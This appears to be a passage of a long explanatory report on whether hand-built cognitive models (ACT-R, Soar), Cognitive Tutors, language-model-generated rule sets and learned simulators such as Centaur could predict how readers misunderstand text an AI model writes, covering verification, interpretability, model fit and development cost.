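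The theorem is false for this text because two of the runs end in "yes". If memory is perfect, as in the timed-automata version, the two runs with forgetting disappear, but the misreading of "it" still leads to a "yes". Changing the sentence to "Do not take the white tablet with the blue capsules" removes that misreading and makes the theorem true. The check improved the text without using any estimated numbers.

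Once the patient can forget, though, the third run comes back and no wording gets rid of it. The modeller could delete the rule about trusting the doctor, but only with evidence that patients don't reason that way. Otherwise the theorem has to be about probabilities:

> For every starting memory in *I* and every parameter setting in an agreed range, the probability that *M* answers "yes" is at most 0.001.

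With the clearer wording, this probability is (1 − *r*) · *q*, where *r* is the chance that the patient recalls the warning and *q* is the chance that a patient who recalls nothing trusts the doctor. Under the illustrative settings used earlier for ACT-R, *r* was about one in 8,000 after a day, so the theorem holds only if *q* is at most about 0.001. Even if half of all patients remembered the warning, *q* could be at most 0.002. The proof would be correct, but it would depend almost entirely on the value of *q* that the modeller chose.

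Neither theorem covers real patients. Suppose the share of patients who would answer "yes" differs from the model's prediction by at most *δ*. The real share is then at most the model's probability plus *δ*. A proof about *M* gives only the model's probability, so guaranteeing a limit of 0.001 for real patients also requires *δ* to be smaller than 0.001. Budiu and Anderson's model did well by the standards of the field, but it overestimated the share of people who missed the error about Moses by nine percentage points, 90 times the limit.

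Only experiments can show how large *δ* is. If about 3,000 patients read the instruction and none of them answers "yes" a day later, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below one in a thousand. But a deployer who has done this no longer needs the model to check that text. The model is worth building only if its accuracy on tested texts carries over to untested ones, and a proof about *M* can't establish that.

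## What does being able to read the rules tell an auditor?

An auditor deciding whether to trust a patient model can read its rules, which nobody can do with a language model. People may call a model interpretable because an auditor can work out what it will do, because an auditor can find out why it made a particular prediction, or because it reaches its answers the way people do. An auditor can learn from the rules what the model does and why, but not whether patients think the same way, and a safety check depends on that.

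### Adding 36 and 23

Whitehill's tutorial proposes six rules with which an older version of ACT-R adds two numbers column by column. For 36 and 23, rules fire seven times:

| Firing | What the rule matches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal is to add two numbers | Starts on the columns |
| 2 | The right-hand column is next | Turns to that column |
| 3 | 6 + 3 is less than 10 | Writes 9 |
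| 4 | The left-hand column is next | Turns to that column |
| 5 | 3 + 2 is less than 10 | Writes 5 |
| 6 | No columns remain | Stops looking for columns |
| 7 | All the columns are done | Ends the task |

An auditor who can read the rules can predict how the model will do a new sum. For 36 + 27, the right-hand column adds up to 13, so the carrying rule writes 3 and carries 1. The trace also shows why the model wrote each digit. For 36 + 23, it wrote 9 because the right-hand column contained 6 and 3. If someone deleted the step that carries the 1, an auditor could predict that the model would answer 53 to 36 + 27 but still get 36 + 23 right.

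None of this shows that people add this way. Someone who adds the tens first (30 + 20 = 50) and then the units (6 + 3 = 9) also gets 59. To find out which method people use, a researcher has to observe them, for example by noting which digit they write first.

Experts in these architectures don't claim that the rules copy the mind exactly. In *Comparing Modeling Idioms in ACT-R and Soar*, Jones, Lebiere and Crossman (2007) compared the programming patterns that each architecture encourages. They concluded that the two architectures have sometimes adopted extreme and opposite constraints, and that the human mind most likely relies on something more mixed or moderate. Lebiere is one of ACT-R's developers.

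### How much a good fit proves

Modellers usually show that their model fits the data and take this as evidence that people work the same way. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), call this a mistake when the theory has free parameters, which are numbers the modeller can adjust. They say a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether the theory could have fitted every plausible result.

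With the settings used earlier, ACT-R gives the warning an activation of −4.6 a day after the patient read it three times. If a study found that 10 per cent of patients remembered the warning, setting the retrieval threshold in the recall equation to −3.7 would reproduce that result. If the study found 90 per cent, a threshold of −5.5 would. ACT-R can match either result, so matching one of them is no evidence for the model.

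Fitting a model to two measurements is harder than fitting it to one. Suppose half the patients remember the warning after a day, which puts the threshold at −4.6. With a decay of 0.5 and noise of 0.4, the model predicts that 8 per cent will remember it after a week. If 30 per cent do, the model is wrong. The modeller could make it fit by raising the noise to 1.15, but that is far above the usual values, and an auditor who reads the settings can object. The adjusted model also makes a new prediction, that 19 per cent will remember the warning after a month.

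Rodgers and Rowe (2002) replied to Roberts and Pashler that theory development should begin, but not end, with good fits. That seems right, since a model that fits nothing isn't worth testing further. But for an auditor deciding whether to rely on a model, the standard in Vanpaemel's *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (2020) is more useful. It holds that a good fit is persuasive if the theory has passed a test it could plausibly have failed. Engelmann and colleagues' retrieval model was at real risk of failing, because it produced only two effects across thousands of settings. Malloy and colleagues' simulated email users were at much less risk, because the researchers had tuned them to match people's improvement.

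### Two models with the same wrong answers

Even a risky prediction that comes true may not identify the mechanism. Taatgen and Anderson, in *Constraints in Cognitive architectures*, acknowledge that several models might produce the same behaviour, and that no quantitative measure of validity exists to choose between them. Anderson had gone further in 1978, arguing that behaviour alone can't settle whether people think in mental pictures or in sentence-like descriptions. A theory of one kind can mimic a theory of the other if the theorist also changes the processes that use the pictures or descriptions.

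Two invented models of the medicine patient show why this matters for checking text:

- **Forgetting.** Every patient understands the warning, but 20 per cent have forgotten it a day later. Half of those trust the doctor and say the combination is fine.
- **Misreading.** Nobody forgets anything, but 20 per cent take "it" in the warning to mean the food. Half of those trust the doctor and say the combination is fine.

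Both models predict that 10 per cent of patients will give the wrong answer, so a study of this leaflet can't show which one is right. If the assistant replaces "it" with "the white tablet", the misreading model predicts no wrong answers, but the forgetting model still predicts 10 per cent. A deployer who chose the misreading model because it fitted the old leaflet would approve the new one, and if the forgetting model is right, one in ten patients would still be in danger.

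Modellers reply that they can test a model against more than people's answers. Taatgen and Anderson list reaction times, errors, choices, eye movements and brain scans among the things an architecture can predict, and fewer rival models can match several of these at once. This reply works well for laboratory tasks in which researchers record all of these, but less well for reader models, because researchers have mostly tested each one on a single kind of data, such as reading times or decisions about emails. For a leaflet, testing several wordings on patients would probably distinguish the rival models faster than brain scans would.

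Taatgen and Anderson also give three signs of a good model: it has few free parameters, it predicts behaviour as well as describing it, and it learns its own knowledge of the task. The third sign makes auditing harder. A modeller who writes rules by hand knows how many there are and often states a reason for them, whereas NL-Soar learned more than half of its rules. An auditor can still read the learned rules, but there are more of them and nobody chose them.

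### Can an architecture fail a test?

Some critics argue that the architectures are too loose to test. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), Cooper and Shallice concluded that Soar had "insecure" methodological foundations, was badly specified as a psychological theory, and did not hold up when closely tested. They did not reject the aim of a single theory of the mind, but said that such a theory needs rigorous testing against data.

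In *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures*, Schultheis makes a similar case against ACT-R by building two models in it. One imitates a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary device that can carry out any computation. The other imitates a counter machine, which can also compute anything but only by adding 1 to a number, subtracting 1 and jumping between instructions. ACT-R can therefore compute whatever a computer can. Newell thought any system with human-level intelligence must have this power. Schultheis doesn't object to the power itself, but to ACT-R providing it in many ways that run at very different speeds.

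Whitehill's rules fire seven times to add 36 and 23, the sum from the trace. At 50 ms per rule, that takes 0.35 seconds, not counting memory and writing. A counter machine can add the same numbers by taking 1 from the 23 and adding 1 to the 36 until the 23 reaches 0, which needs 70 firings, or 3.5 seconds. Both models run in ACT-R and answer 59, but their times differ tenfold, so the prediction of how long people take comes mainly from the modeller's rules.

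Schultheis also counted about 50 adjustable parameters in ACT-R and reviewed 35 modelling papers from 2007 and 2008. Seventeen of them had considerably changed or extended the architecture. Some still used older versions, and modellers rarely rebuilt old models in the new version to check that it still explained the old results. An auditor who hears that ACT-R has explained hundreds of experiments should therefore ask which versions explained them.

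Defenders of the architectures have several replies:

- Richard Young proposed that a model deserves trust to the extent that it goes along with the architecture's own tendencies instead of forcing its behaviour. Schultheis answers that nobody has clearly defined this, and that the architecture should rule out bad models by itself.
- Howes and Young (1997), in *The Role of Cognitive Architecture in Modeling the User*, argue that Soar does this in at least one respect, because its learning mechanism enforces some aspects of a model and rules others out.
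- Taatgen, in *Poppering the Newell test*, agrees that a theory should exclude false models, and gives a case where ACT-R does. According to an ACT-R model of how children learn the past tense, no language could have regular forms for its common words and irregular forms for its rare ones, because remembering an exception pays off only for a word that people use often.
- Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, argues that an architecture can develop scientifically even if no single experiment can refute it, provided that researchers follow broadly the principles of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. For Lakatos, a revision counts as progress if the revised theory accounts for more than the old one did.

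The past-tense case is the best of these replies because it specifies something linguists could find that would count against the theory. Young's idea may also be more useful to an auditor than to a theorist. Schultheis's counter machine does its arithmetic with special commands inside the rules, and an auditor can spot those commands in the text of a patient model and ask why they are there.

An auditor can avoid much of this dispute, because a finished model of a patient has fixed rules and numbers. If it predicts that 2 per cent of patients will misunderstand a leaflet and 15 per cent do, it has failed. The architecture's flexibility matters when nobody has tested that particular model. Knowing that it was built in ACT-R is then little reassurance, because a bad model of the patient could be built in ACT-R too.

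### The theory and the program

Two programs can run the same rules differently, because the theory leaves some details to the programmer. Gall and Frühwirth say that the lack of a formal definition has allowed "technical ad-hoc artifacts" into the original ACT-R software. They don't give a case in which such an artifact changed a model's predictions, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Under their definition, if the patient has requested the warning from memory and no rule matches in the meantime, the simulated clock jumps to the moment the warning arrives. If another rule does match, it fires during the memory search, so a patient with a rule for swallowing whatever is on the table could do so before the warning arrives. An auditor could not learn this from the warning chunk or the swallowing rule.

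Timing can also change the outcome when the rules stay the same. Gall and Frühwirth give the time for a rule to fire as 50 ms in their informal description and as 0.5 seconds in their formal definition, which is presumably a slip. Suppose memory needs 0.45 seconds to find the warning, and one harmless rule fires before the simulated patient decides whether to swallow both medicines. At 50 ms per rule, the patient decides before memory finds the warning and swallows both, whereas at 0.5 seconds the warning comes first and the patient may decide not to.

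A rule that looks complete may still depend on the version of ACT-R it was written for. Whitehill's six rules track unfinished work on a stack of goals, which the developers replaced with a single goal buffer in version 5, so the rules would not run as written in later versions. An auditor therefore needs the program's version, every parameter setting and any changes the modeller made to the modules, as well as the rules. Running the model in a second implementation would be a sensible check, since ACT-R has also been written in Python and Java.

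Gall and Frühwirth offer partial protection by proving that every run of their detailed version, which specifies timings and how to choose between rules, is also possible in a simpler version that leaves those details open. So if no run of the simpler version ends in a harmful belief, no run of the detailed one does either.

### What an auditor can do with the rules

The clearest gain from readable rules is that people who know patients can dispute one assumption at a time. A pharmacist who has never heard of ACT-R can read "if memory returns nothing, trust the doctor" and object that many patients would phone the pharmacy. The modeller can then add that rule and calculate its effect. If the model's forgetful patients were equally likely to trust the doctor or admit they don't know, and the new rule has the same utility as those two, the share who trust the doctor falls from a half to a third.

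Jones and colleagues suggest that this is fairly typical, since they found that each programming pattern they studied translates relatively directly into changes in decision times, memory access and error rates. The effects of numerical parameters are harder to predict from reading the rules. For example, a modest change in the decay rate can multiply the patient's chance of recall by a factor of hundreds.

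A trace also helps locate a failure. If the simulated patient answers that the combination is allowed, the auditor can check the trace to see whether the model linked "it" to the food or lost the warning from memory overnight. A model that compares texts by their embeddings gives the auditor only a similarity score, with no readable steps to explain it.

Being able to read the rules helps an auditor less as their number grows. A reader can keep six rules for addition in mind, but not the 8,000 rules of a Soar pilot, even if each one is clear. Even careful readers can miss errors in far smaller models. Langenfeld and colleagues' solver found a copy-and-paste error that had gone unnoticed in a set of only ten rules.

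That is one anecdote, and none of the experiments described so far measured how well people can predict or debug a cognitive model from its rules. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving one group of reviewers the rules of a patient model and another group only a list of its past answers, then asking both groups which of several new leaflets the simulated patient will misunderstand. They could also plant an error in the model and see which group notices that something is wrong. If the group with the rules did no better, readable rules would still be useful to a solver, but they would be a poor reason for a human auditor to trust the model.

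## How much work does each model take, and can language models do it?

Researchers built almost every reader model described so far by hand, for one experiment or one kind of text. An AI assistant writes about anything its users ask for, so whether such models could check its output depends on how much work each one takes and how much of that work language models can now do.

### From a leaflet to a running model

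The best accounts of this work come from Cognitive Tutors, teaching programs that follow a student's reasoning with rules based on ACT-R. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, and Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe how developers build the rules. For the medicine instruction, the same approach would take five steps:

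1. Find out what patients do with such a text. Researchers interview people, ask them to think aloud and study their mistakes. This is called cognitive task analysis.
2. Write rules that reproduce the ways people go about it, including the wrong ones.
3. Supply the starting knowledge, which means what the patient already believes about tablets and doctors, and the form in which the text enters memory.
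4. Choose the numbers, such as the decay rate and the starting utility of each rule.
5. Compare the model's answers with those of patients who played no part in the earlier steps, then go back and revise.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Some tutors set problems in ordinary English, and Anderson, Corbett and colleagues chose not to model how students understand the wording, because that "would just be too much to feasibly model". They instead gave the model a description of what a student would have understood. They warn that modellers find it hard not to build part of the solution into that description.

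The warning chunk used earlier to explain ACT-R has this flaw. One of its slots contains "status: forbidden", which is the conclusion the patient should draw from the text. A model that starts from this chunk can predict forgetting, but it doesn't model comprehension.

Mili, MacKlem and colleagues (2004), in *Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models*, say that models of a single task "easily exceed thousands of rules". They add that modellers usually start from scratch and validate their models only by testing, but they don't report how many hours this takes. Model sizes vary more than their phrase suggests. Whitehill's model of addition has six rules, the spatial-reasoning model has about 40, NL-Soar started with 929 and the largest Soar pilot has more than 8,000. Thousands of rules are more typical of programs that do a whole job than of most laboratory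 models.

### Tools that cut the work

Several tools reduce the coding a modeller has to do. CogTool, from Carnegie Mellon University, lets a designer demonstrate a task on pictures of a screen, then turns the demonstration into an ACT-R model that predicts how long a practised user will take. Herbal, a higher-level language from Pennsylvania State University, translates descriptions of a task into Soar rules. The Python library pyactr lets people who know Python build ACT-R models without learning Lisp, the language of the original software.

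CogTool works because a practised user's steps are mostly visible. The designer clicks where the user would click, and the tool adds the mental steps using standard rules. A designer can't demonstrate misunderstanding a warning by clicking, so someone still has to work out the reader's mental steps.

The best figures for hours saved come from tutoring software. In *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009) cite published estimates that an hour of instruction takes 200 to 300 hours to develop. The Algebra and Geometry Cognitive Tutors took roughly 200. Among projects that used the Aleven group's authoring tools, CTAT, four that produced more than an hour of instruction took 48 to 107 hours of development per hour of instruction. Projects that produced an hour or less were no faster than the old estimates. Aleven and colleagues conclude that the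 tools made development four to eight times as cost-effective, partly because non-programmers could do the work at lower pay. They call the estimates rough, and caution that the older projects were larger and may have produced better tutors.

Most of this saving came from leaving out the rules. Someone building an "example-tracing" tutor solves a problem on screen in each acceptable way. The tool records the solutions as a graph, and the tutor compares students' steps with it. About 44,000 students had used tutors built with CTAT by the time of a later review by Aleven (2014).

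The equivalent for a leaflet would be a list of the ways a patient might interpret each sentence. An auditor could read the list easily, but it would apply only to that leaflet, whereas a set of rules might also apply to the next one.

### How a Cognitive Tutor uses its rules

Aleven gives a small model for adding fractions. Suppose a student adding 1/6 and 3/8 types a number as the common denominator. The tutor runs its rules to find every step the rules allow at that point, then checks whether the student's number is among them. Developers call this model tracing.

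| Student types | Rule that produces the number | What the tutor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Use the least common multiple | Accept it |
| 48 | Multiply the denominators | Accept it |
| 72 | Use any common multiple | Accept it |
| 14 | Add the denominators (a deliberately faulty rule) | Reject it and explain this mistake |
| 20 | None | Reject it without knowing why |

The tutor also keeps running estimates of the probability that the student has mastered each rule and uses these estimates to choose the next problem.

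The rule for 72 checks the number the student typed and accepts it if it is a common multiple. If it picked a common multiple at random, it would almost never pick the student's number. Checking the typed number is sensible in a tutor, which only has to recognise what a student has just done. A checker has to predict what readers will do before any of them has seen the text, including how many will make each mistake. The fraction model includes the mistake some students make of adding the denominators, but it doesn't estimate how many make it, which could be one in five or one in a thousand.

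The geometry tutor uses bigger shortcuts. Its unit on angles teaches 17 theorems, and its rules can find every route through a problem, but the model doesn't process the diagram. Whoever writes a problem lists in advance how the angles relate and what each one measures, and the model's last rule copies the stored answer. Aleven explains that this reduced the cost of building the tutor and made new problems easier to write. Later research found that students understood geometry more deeply when the software made them show how a theorem applied to the diagram, reasoning the model had left out.

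A reader model can't use the same shortcut, because if the modeller stores the belief a patient will form, the model can only return what the modeller already expected.

### What the large trial found

When Aleven wrote, about 500,000 students in the United States used Cognitive Tutors each year, far more people than have encountered any reader model. Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues reported in *Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School in the Big City* (1997) that Pittsburgh classes with an algebra tutor outperformed comparison classes by 15 per cent on standardised tests and by 100 per cent on tests that stressed real-world problems.

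A much larger trial found less. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned schools either to Cognitive Tutor Algebra I or to their existing algebra course, and published the results in 2014. The trial covered 147 schools and 18,000 students in seven states, according to the news site K-12 Dive. The results appear in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* (2007), a project page from the US agency that began funding the trial that year:

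- In the first year, test scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.
- In the second year, high schools with the tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. That would move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile.
- Middle schools showed a similar difference in the second year, but it was not statistically significant.

*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a less favorable government review from the What Works Clearinghouse, lists neither year's difference as significant for grades 8 to 12.

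Even the better result gives little evidence of whether the rules describe students' thinking. Schools in the trial adopted a whole course, with teacher-led lessons three days a week and software on two, so the benefit could have come from either. Sales and Pane (2018) found from activity logs that students often moved on without having shown mastery, which bypassed one of the model's main uses. Students did this much more often in the second year, when the effect was larger.

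Developers have since relied less on complete sets of rules. According to Koedinger and Aleven's *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, they often list the separate skills a student needs without writing a program that uses them. They then use logs from the tutors to find errors in the list. In algebra, for example, they found that students had particular trouble combining simple expressions into longer ones. Experts tend to miss such skills because they learned them without noticing. Students learned more from a tutor with focused practice on this skill than from the original.

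Writing a patient model from expert knowledge alone is risky, because pharmacists learned to read leaflets correctly long ago and may not notice which step a patient gets wrong.

### What would it take to cover everything an assistant writes?

Nobody has published a figure for reader models, but the tutoring figures allow a rough estimate. It assumes that an assistant's output falls into 1,000 kinds of text, such as dosing instructions, tenancy advice and summaries of medical results, and that a model for each kind takes as much work to build as one hour of tutoring. A person is taken to work 1,800 hours a year.

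| Hours per kind of text | Where the figure comes from | Hours for 1,000 kinds | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Most efficient CTAT project | 48,000 | 27 |
| 200 | Algebra and Geometry tutors | 200,000 | 111 |
| 300 | Upper published estimate | 300,000 | 167 |

A large AI developer could afford any of these, but the models might not work. Tutor developers spend some of their hours on screens and hints, which a reader model doesn't need, but they don't model how people understand language, which is the hardest part of building a reader model. A model of dosing instructions might also fail on one with an unusual exception, so 1,000 models might not cover 1,000 kinds of text.

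The work of building a tutor is also spread over many students, since half a million can use the same hour of algebra every year. A leaflet with a million readers could justify 200 hours of modelling, but a reply that one person reads once could be worth modelling only if an existing model already covered it.

### Language models that write the rules

SimStudent, a module that Aleven and colleagues described in 2009, was an attempt to automate rule-writing. It learned rules from worked examples and an author's corrections, and accounted for data from algebra students with about 80 per cent accuracy, but no real tutor had used it at that time. In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared chatbots as assistants for writing ACT-R and Soar models. They found that people had to prompt and debug repeatedly because the chatbots handled the architectures' special syntax poorly.

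The 2025 systems remove the person from that loop. In *NL2GenSym*, one language model reads a puzzle in English, along with documentation and example rules, and writes Soar rules. Soar runs the rules immediately, then a second language model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the cycle repeats. The test was 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug.

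| Method | Puzzles solved | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hand-written rules | 84% | 27,019 |
| Language model, no example | 0% | None |
| Language model, one example | 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 66% (Qwen Max) | 20,344 and 20,670 |
| Full loop | 86% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 91% (Qwen Max) | 14 and 16 |

The loop clearly works, since the success rate fell by 23 percentage points without the second language model's criticism. The comparison with hand-written rules is less meaningful, because the researchers kept those rules deliberately simple, did not optimise them, and gave them to the language models as a starting example.

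The experiment used no human data, and its results don't resemble human behaviour. At the usual 50 milliseconds per decision cycle, the generated rules solve a jug puzzle in about 0.8 seconds, faster than people do, while the hand-written rules take over 22 minutes on average. One set of generated rules was fast because it predicted the result of each move and never returned to an earlier state, which requires perfect memory of the states already visited.

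Mili and colleagues separated two requirements for a cognitive model, doing the task and doing it in a human way. *NL2GenSym* tests only the first, and its rewards for efficiency work against the second. For a patient model, the second is almost all that matters, because a model that always understands the leaflet can't show which patients won't.

### Rules from interviews with drivers

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NL2CA*, did use human data. They had 34 people drive through three virtual-reality scenarios, with about 70 drives in each, and interviewed them about what they had decided and why. The system then built a model in four stages:

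1. A language model translates each piece of an interview into a logical formula of the form "whenever this holds, that holds".
2. Other language models criticise the formula, and another revises it.
3. A language model turns the formula into a rule for pyactr. If the code fails to run, it gets the error message and tries again.
4. The system runs the rules on situations from the human drives. Rules that lead to the choice the person made get a reward, which raises their utility.

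The table gives the share of drives that ended successfully. Deng and colleagues also tried a version in which the language model filled in what the drivers left unsaid. The averages for people and for this version are calculated from their figures.

| Scenario | People | Hand-built model | Rules from interviews | Rules with gaps filled by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 54% | 25% | 59% | 12% |
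| Junction with a pedestrian | 84% | 75% | 86% | 77% |
| Lane change | 86% | 96% | 91% | 64% |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 79% | 51% |

Deng and colleagues emphasise that the interview rules beat the hand-built model. For a reader model, it matters more that the rules' success rates came closest to people's in all three scenarios. On average, their choices also matched people's best in the ten situations with the most human decisions. But people took 16 seconds to get through the junction, while the interview rules took 7 and the hand-built model took 10. The system drove in the same three scenarios it learned from, so the results don't show how it would do in others.

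As the last column shows, adding the language model's own knowledge made the simulated drivers less like real ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the additions made the rules' conditions too narrow, which left the simulated drivers fewer options in each situation. This is a warning for anyone who asks a language model to write a patient model from scratch, because they would rely entirely on that kind of knowledge.

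Interviews are also a limited source of rules. Drivers can explain why they braked, but a patient who overlooked the "not" in the warning can't report a mistake they didn't notice. Interviews would work for a rule like "if I can't remember, I trust the doctor", but would miss the misreadings that the retrieval models predict.

The translation also loses some of what people do say. Rules can't express "until" or "eventually", so Deng and colleagues' system marks any formula containing them as an error. If a patient said "I'd keep the capsules in the drawer until I'd finished the tablets", that statement would add nothing to the model.

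### The cost that remains

The language models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so an agent could probably write a patient model of 40 rules, run it and repair its syntax with little help. That would remove much of the work in the second step of building a model and part of the work in the fourth.

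Agents do well on software partly because they can run tests to check their work. They can also check a model of a jug puzzle by running it to see whether it reaches the solution. But a patient model has to be checked against the answers patients give the next day, which an agent can't get by running code. Confirming a limit of one wrong belief in a thousand would take about 3,000 readers for a single leaflet, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. Testing one text of each of the 1,000 kinds would take 500,000 hours of participants' time, more than the highest estimate for writing the models.

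A good fit is also weaker evidence when models take little work to build. A researcher who spends months on one model learns something if it matches the data. An agent can write a hundred models in an afternoon, and several will match by luck, so the deployer needs to test them on data the agent has never seen.

Then somebody has to read the rules. At five minutes per rule, a 40-rule model takes a little over three hours to review, and 1,000 such models take about 3,300 hours, or under two person-years. That is a manageable amount of work, but if agents write a thousand rules per model, reviewing 1,000 models takes about 83,000 hours. Agents have little reason to keep models small unless someone tells them to, since adding a rule takes them almost no effort.

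When a language model writes the rules, the reviewer also has no human author to ask why a rule is there. Deng and colleagues' method is a good substitute because each rule starts from something a driver said, and a reviewer can compare the two. A solver can check generated rules for dead ends as easily as hand-written ones, but it can't check whether patients think the way the rules describe.

Cognitive Tutors are an example of how human data might be collected with less work. They record every step a student takes, so their developers get evidence about their list of skills from ordinary use. A deployer with many users could ask a small share of them, a day after they read an answer, what they took from it. Users would have to agree to this, and those who agree may read more carefully than those who don't. But the responses would come from actual users reading the assistant's own texts,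 and the deployer could keep collecting them as the assistant's writing changed.

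## How do hand-built models compare with simulators learned from human data?

A deployer who had collected thousands of readers' answers could train a neural network on them to predict what the next reader will say, instead of turning the answers into rules. The best-known attempt at something like this is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

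### Ten million choices

Binz and colleagues rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with one transcript for each participant's session. In a gambling task, the transcript describes two slot machines and records which one the person chose each time and what it paid. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict these choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

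For the first test, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants. They compared Centaur with 14 models from psychology and statistics, each made for a particular kind of task, such as prospect theory for choices between gambles. Centaur predicted the behavior of the held-back participants better than these models in all but one experiment. Further tests changed the experiment as well as the participants. For example, in the two-step task, people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure, and the researchers tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets.

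The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to what a person did, calculated from Binz and colleagues' log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
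| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the magic carpet task and 33 per cent on the task with three slot machines. The specialised model had learned its settings from a task with two machines and did little better than guessing with three, which should worry anyone who builds reader models by hand.

The comparison slightly favors Centaur because it is given each person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. It can therefore adjust to a cautious or erratic player, whereas each rival model used one set of parameters for everybody. The paper's main text doesn't name ACT-R among the rivals, so the results don't show how an ACT-R model would have done. The experiments are mostly about learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues intend to add psycholinguistics later, but so far little in the training data resembles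 a patient reading a leaflet and answering a question about it the next day.

### A reader who has not answered yet

Someone checking a new leaflet has no earlier answers from the patient, so the simulator has to produce the whole response by itself. This is harder than predicting a person's next choice from their previous fifty.

Binz and colleagues tested this in three experiments by feeding Centaur's own choices back to it. In a slot-machine task it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average against 52.8), and in the two-step task it reproduced the spread of strategies across people. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that the behaviour Centaur generates on its own systematically diverges from human data, even in a type of task it was trained on. It concludes that Centaur isn't yet a reliable stand-in for participants. This is the most damaging criticism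 for checking text, because a checker would need the simulator to generate readers' behaviour on its own.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism, and so can't lead to a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar complaint in its title, though it praises the dataset. A deployer doesn't need a theory if the predictions are right, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* allows that an opaque simulator could still be a valuable synthetic participant. But without a mechanism, there is less reason to expect the predictions to stay right on a text unlike the training data.

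In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) try to measure how closely Centaur's workings resemble a person's. According to psychologists, people doing the two-step task learn from each reward, work out where each spaceship tends to lead, and keep their first choice in mind until the reward arrives, all with a working memory of three or four items. Of these features, Da Pelo and colleagues credit Centaur only with keeping the first choice in mind. Its record of the session doesn't fade or fill up. A simulated patient built on a model like Centaur would forget the warning only if the training data had taught it that people forget, and data from single laboratory sessions are a poor guide to what people forget overnight.

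Their other argument is weaker. When they gave five ordinary language models information about how the task's rewards work, the models came close to Centaur's fit, with average negative log-likelihoods of 0.54 to 0.58 against 0.51 (lower is better). But when they withheld the reward information for the current trial from two of the models, the fit fell almost to chance, at 0.67 and 0.69. Much of the close fit therefore came from the reward information. They also estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling on only 300 decisions, and they advise caution about the comparison.

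Binz and colleagues say the next step is to translate Centaur into a theory. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that Binz wants outside researchers to validate the model, and that the team plans to quadruple the training data and include people from a wider range of societies.

The paper's best answer to the complaint about explanation is a worked example. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. From the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formula, this fitted worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters). The researchers then found that in every choice Centaur predicted well and the formula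 didn't, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A readable formula that takes a weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

This is one small task whose input is eight binary digits, but the result weakens the suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues that a model of people must trade interpretability against accuracy. The researchers used the opaque model to find where the readable one was wrong, and after correcting the readable model they no longer needed the opaque one to make predictions.

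### Explicit beliefs and a language model to read the text

Several 2026 systems keep a readable account of the simulated person's beliefs and use a language model for the parts involving ordinary language. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, did this for people an AI is trying to persuade. They first had GPT-5 argue with volunteers, who rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted part of the way back.

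Their simulated person is a Bayesian network, a small graph of beliefs in which a change to one alters the probability of others. For the patient, the central belief might be "the tablet is safe with the blue capsules", and one connected to it might be "my doctor would have warned me". Each message goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. For each one it scores how strongly the claim supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
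2. A fixed rule uses those scores to adjust the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes the simulated person's reply.

An auditor can read the graph, the rule, the probabilities after each message, and the scores from the first step, but not the reasons for those scores.

One of the six persuaders tested only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Plain language models, which played the target without a belief network, moved 0.08 to 0.10 further for this persuader than for GPT-5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Bayesian target moved 0.07 less for it than for GPT-5. When the researchers ranked the persuaders by how far each moved the target, the repetitive one came first or second with the plain language models and last with the Bayesian target. A checker that used a plain language model as its reader could therefore flag the wrong texts as manipulative.

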